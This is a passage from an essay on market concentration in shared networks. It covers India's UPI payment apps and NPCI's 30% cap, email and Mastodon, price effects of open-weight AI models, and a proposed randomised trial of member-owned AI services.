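This is good evidence that customers can save money by joining such a network, but it is poor evidence of a yardstick effect because it does not show what the private providers would have charged without the network. They may have cut their prices in response and still been more expensive, or not reacted at all. A town that builds its own network may also have had unusually bad private service to begin with.

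### India's payment network

The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets people in India send money directly between bank accounts with a phone app. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) runs the network. Banks own NPCI, as they once owned Visa. A customer of any bank can use any approved app and pay someone who uses a different app. The network handled 22.6 billion payments in March 2026.

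Despite this openness, two apps handle most of the payments. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026) reports their shares by number of payments.

| App | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe, which Walmart backs | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| Both | 85.1% | 77.0% |

In October 2026, PhonePe and Google Pay alone contributed about 3,050 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, down from about 3,670 two years earlier. Smaller apps are gaining, and the share of the three largest fell from 95.2% in January 2024 to 87% in May 2026, according to Outlook Business' *PhonePe Google Pay combined UPI market share drops below 80* (2026). The index is still far above 1,800 points, the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

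In November 2020 NPCI announced that no outside company's app could carry more than 30% of payments, averaged over three months. It gave the largest apps until the end of 2022 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of 2024 and again to 31 December 2026. In early December, a source told Business Standard that another extension was likely but that NPCI had not decided. NPCI may also raise the limit.

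At the pace of the past two years, Google Pay's share would fall to the 30% limit in about eight months, but PhonePe's would take more than eleven years. NPCI's enforcement is mild, since an app at the limit must stop signing up new users but can keep serving its existing ones. If PhonePe's users kept making the same number of payments, the network would have to grow by half before the app's share fell to 30%. That growth is possible, since PhonePe's chief executive says that 450 million people use UPI and another 600 million could join.

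The method would have worked faster if NPCI had enforced it from the start. The network handled only about 2 billion payments a month when NPCI announced the cap, according to NPCI's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2021). Volume has since grown about elevenfold, and most of the new users could have signed up with other apps. The cap would still leave the market concentrated, because two apps with 30% each would alone add 1,800 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

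Smaller payment apps attribute PhonePe and Google Pay's lead to more than user habit. Eastern Eye's *Amazon and Meta challenge PhonePe and Google Pay's 80 per cent hold* reports that in April 2026, Amazon Pay, WhatsApp and others planned to complain to NPCI about how the leaders sign up users, use their contact lists and get access to features such as automatic payments. Smaller apps also have trouble making money because, since January 2020, apps have earned no fee from merchants on ordinary UPI payments. This favours companies that can afford years of losses.

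NPCI planned to allow a 0.4% fee on merchant payments above 2,000 rupees (about $21) from October 2026, but postponed it two days before it was due. A fee might help small apps survive, but CIOL's *NPCI May Delay UPI Market Share Cap Amid MDR Uncertainty* (2026) notes that it would also help the leading apps. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that apps could earn up to $1.1 billion a year from the fee by March 2028, and Khaleej Times' *Big to get bigger* (2026) calculates that PhonePe and Google Pay would get about $900 million of that.

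The two apps have less power than firms with such high shares would have in most industries. They could not charge merchants for ordinary payments, and an unhappy user can install another app and keep the same bank account. They can still use payment records to sell loans, and a failure at PhonePe would interrupt nearly half the country's UPI payments, at least until people switched. Nobody knows how concentrated Indian payments would be if each company had built a closed network instead of using UPI. But UPI does show that two firms can remain dominant for years even with shared rules and easy switching.

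### Email and Mastodon

Anyone can run an email server and write to any address without asking permission. But most people use a large company's service, such as Google's Gmail or Microsoft's Outlook, because it is free, convenient and good at blocking spam.

Spam filtering also gives the large services power over everyone else. A message is of little use if Gmail puts it in the junk folder, so other operators have to satisfy Google's filters. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to prove their identity and make it easy to unsubscribe. These rules are reasonable, but Google imposed them without a vote by any association of email users.

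Mastodon is a social network that runs on thousands of independent servers, and its users can follow one another across servers. Many newcomers found choosing a server confusing, so in 2023 Mastodon's own app began to steer them to mastodon.social, which the software's nonprofit developer runs. That server is much larger than most of the others. The change made joining easier but concentrated more users on one server, and Mastodon as a whole has remained far smaller than the networks of X and Meta.

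People can leave a large provider more easily if they can take what they value with them. Someone who owns a web domain can move its email addresses to another company, but a Gmail user who leaves must give their contacts a new address. Mastodon users can transfer their followers to a new server, but not their old posts. For AI services, the equivalents are a person's conversation history, saved instructions and connections to other software, which open-weight models do not make portable.

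### Prices and use of open-weight models

Open-weight models are the closest thing AI has to a shared resource at scale, and the timing of some price cuts suggests that they have affected dominant firms. In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, and sold access to it very cheaply. About two weeks later, Alibaba cut the price of one of its closed models by 97%, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. But ByteDance had also launched very cheap closed models that month, so the cuts may have been a response to ByteDance rather than to the open-weight model.

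Mozilla's estimate of a fiftyfold fall in the price of GPT-4-level work has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the fall open models caused. Developers also tend to publish open models for work that is in high demand and becoming cheap to do. Because of this selection problem, some of the fall might have happened without open models.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They found that the dominance of Google, Meta and OpenAI had declined sharply as downloads shifted first to independent developers and community groups, and then to Chinese companies. They warned that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models might be the start of a new concentration. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because a company can download a model once and serve a million people, while an automated testing system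 may download the same model a thousand times.

OpenRouter's figures are closer to actual use, at least among its own customers. Open-weight models process more text there, but closed developers earn more revenue. People may be using open models for large amounts of cheap work and paying much more for closed models to do difficult work.

Companies publish nearly all the leading open models, so even proof that open models lower prices would not show that cooperatives do. It would support member-owned services only if people needed those services to use the models.

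### A study that could isolate the effect

No study has isolated the effect of a cooperative or a commons on who has capable AI, or on how dominant AI companies treat their customers. The existing services are too small and too new to show one, and the people who join them differ from those who don't. A randomised trial could measure the effect, and economists have already run trials of this kind with crop traders.

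*Pass through Competition and Entry in Agricultural Markets* describes three experiments with African traders, including one on how new entrants affect market prices. In a separate study, Casaburi and Reed (2022) subsidised randomly chosen cocoa traders but not their competitors. Both groups paid farmers similar prices, but 27% of farmers selling to subsidised traders received payment in advance, compared with 15% of those selling to the others. Someone who compared only prices might have missed this benefit. A trial in AI would therefore also have to record terms such as how long a supplier keeps data, how much notice it gives before ending a service and whether it permits outside audits.

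The trial would work best where buyers negotiate with suppliers separately, as hospitals and universities often do, because a developer's public price list is the same for everyone. Researchers could divide the buyers into regional purchasing groups and assign each group at random to one of three arrangements for two years:

- a member-owned AI service, with a fixed subsidy
- vouchers of the same value for any commercial AI service
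- nothing until the trial ends

The vouchers are needed because the credit union and rice studies could not separate the effect of ownership from the effect of subsidy. If contracts improved equally under the first two arrangements, the subsidy would be the more likely cause. In each region that got the member-owned service, only half the buyers, again chosen at random, could join. Better contracts for the buyers who could not join would be direct evidence of a yardstick effect.

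To measure capability, independent graders could mark the same set of tasks from every buyer without knowing which service produced the work. Researchers could also cut off each buyer's access to its main supplier for a day, with advance notice, and record how much work continued. They would need to keep tracking suppliers that withdrew from a region, since large banks responded to credit unions mainly by leaving.

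If contract prices typically vary by 20% between regions, such a trial would need about 63 regions under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference, and about 250 to detect a 5% difference. Kumse's study had two provinces, and the Inference Cooperative is a single service with members scattered across the internet, so neither could be nearly this precise.

The trial would still miss any effect on prices that developers set worldwide. It also could not test whether a commons can train a frontier model, since nobody can build dozens of such projects and assign them at random. To answer that question, researchers would have to follow a few large projects closely and compare each with a forecast made before it began.
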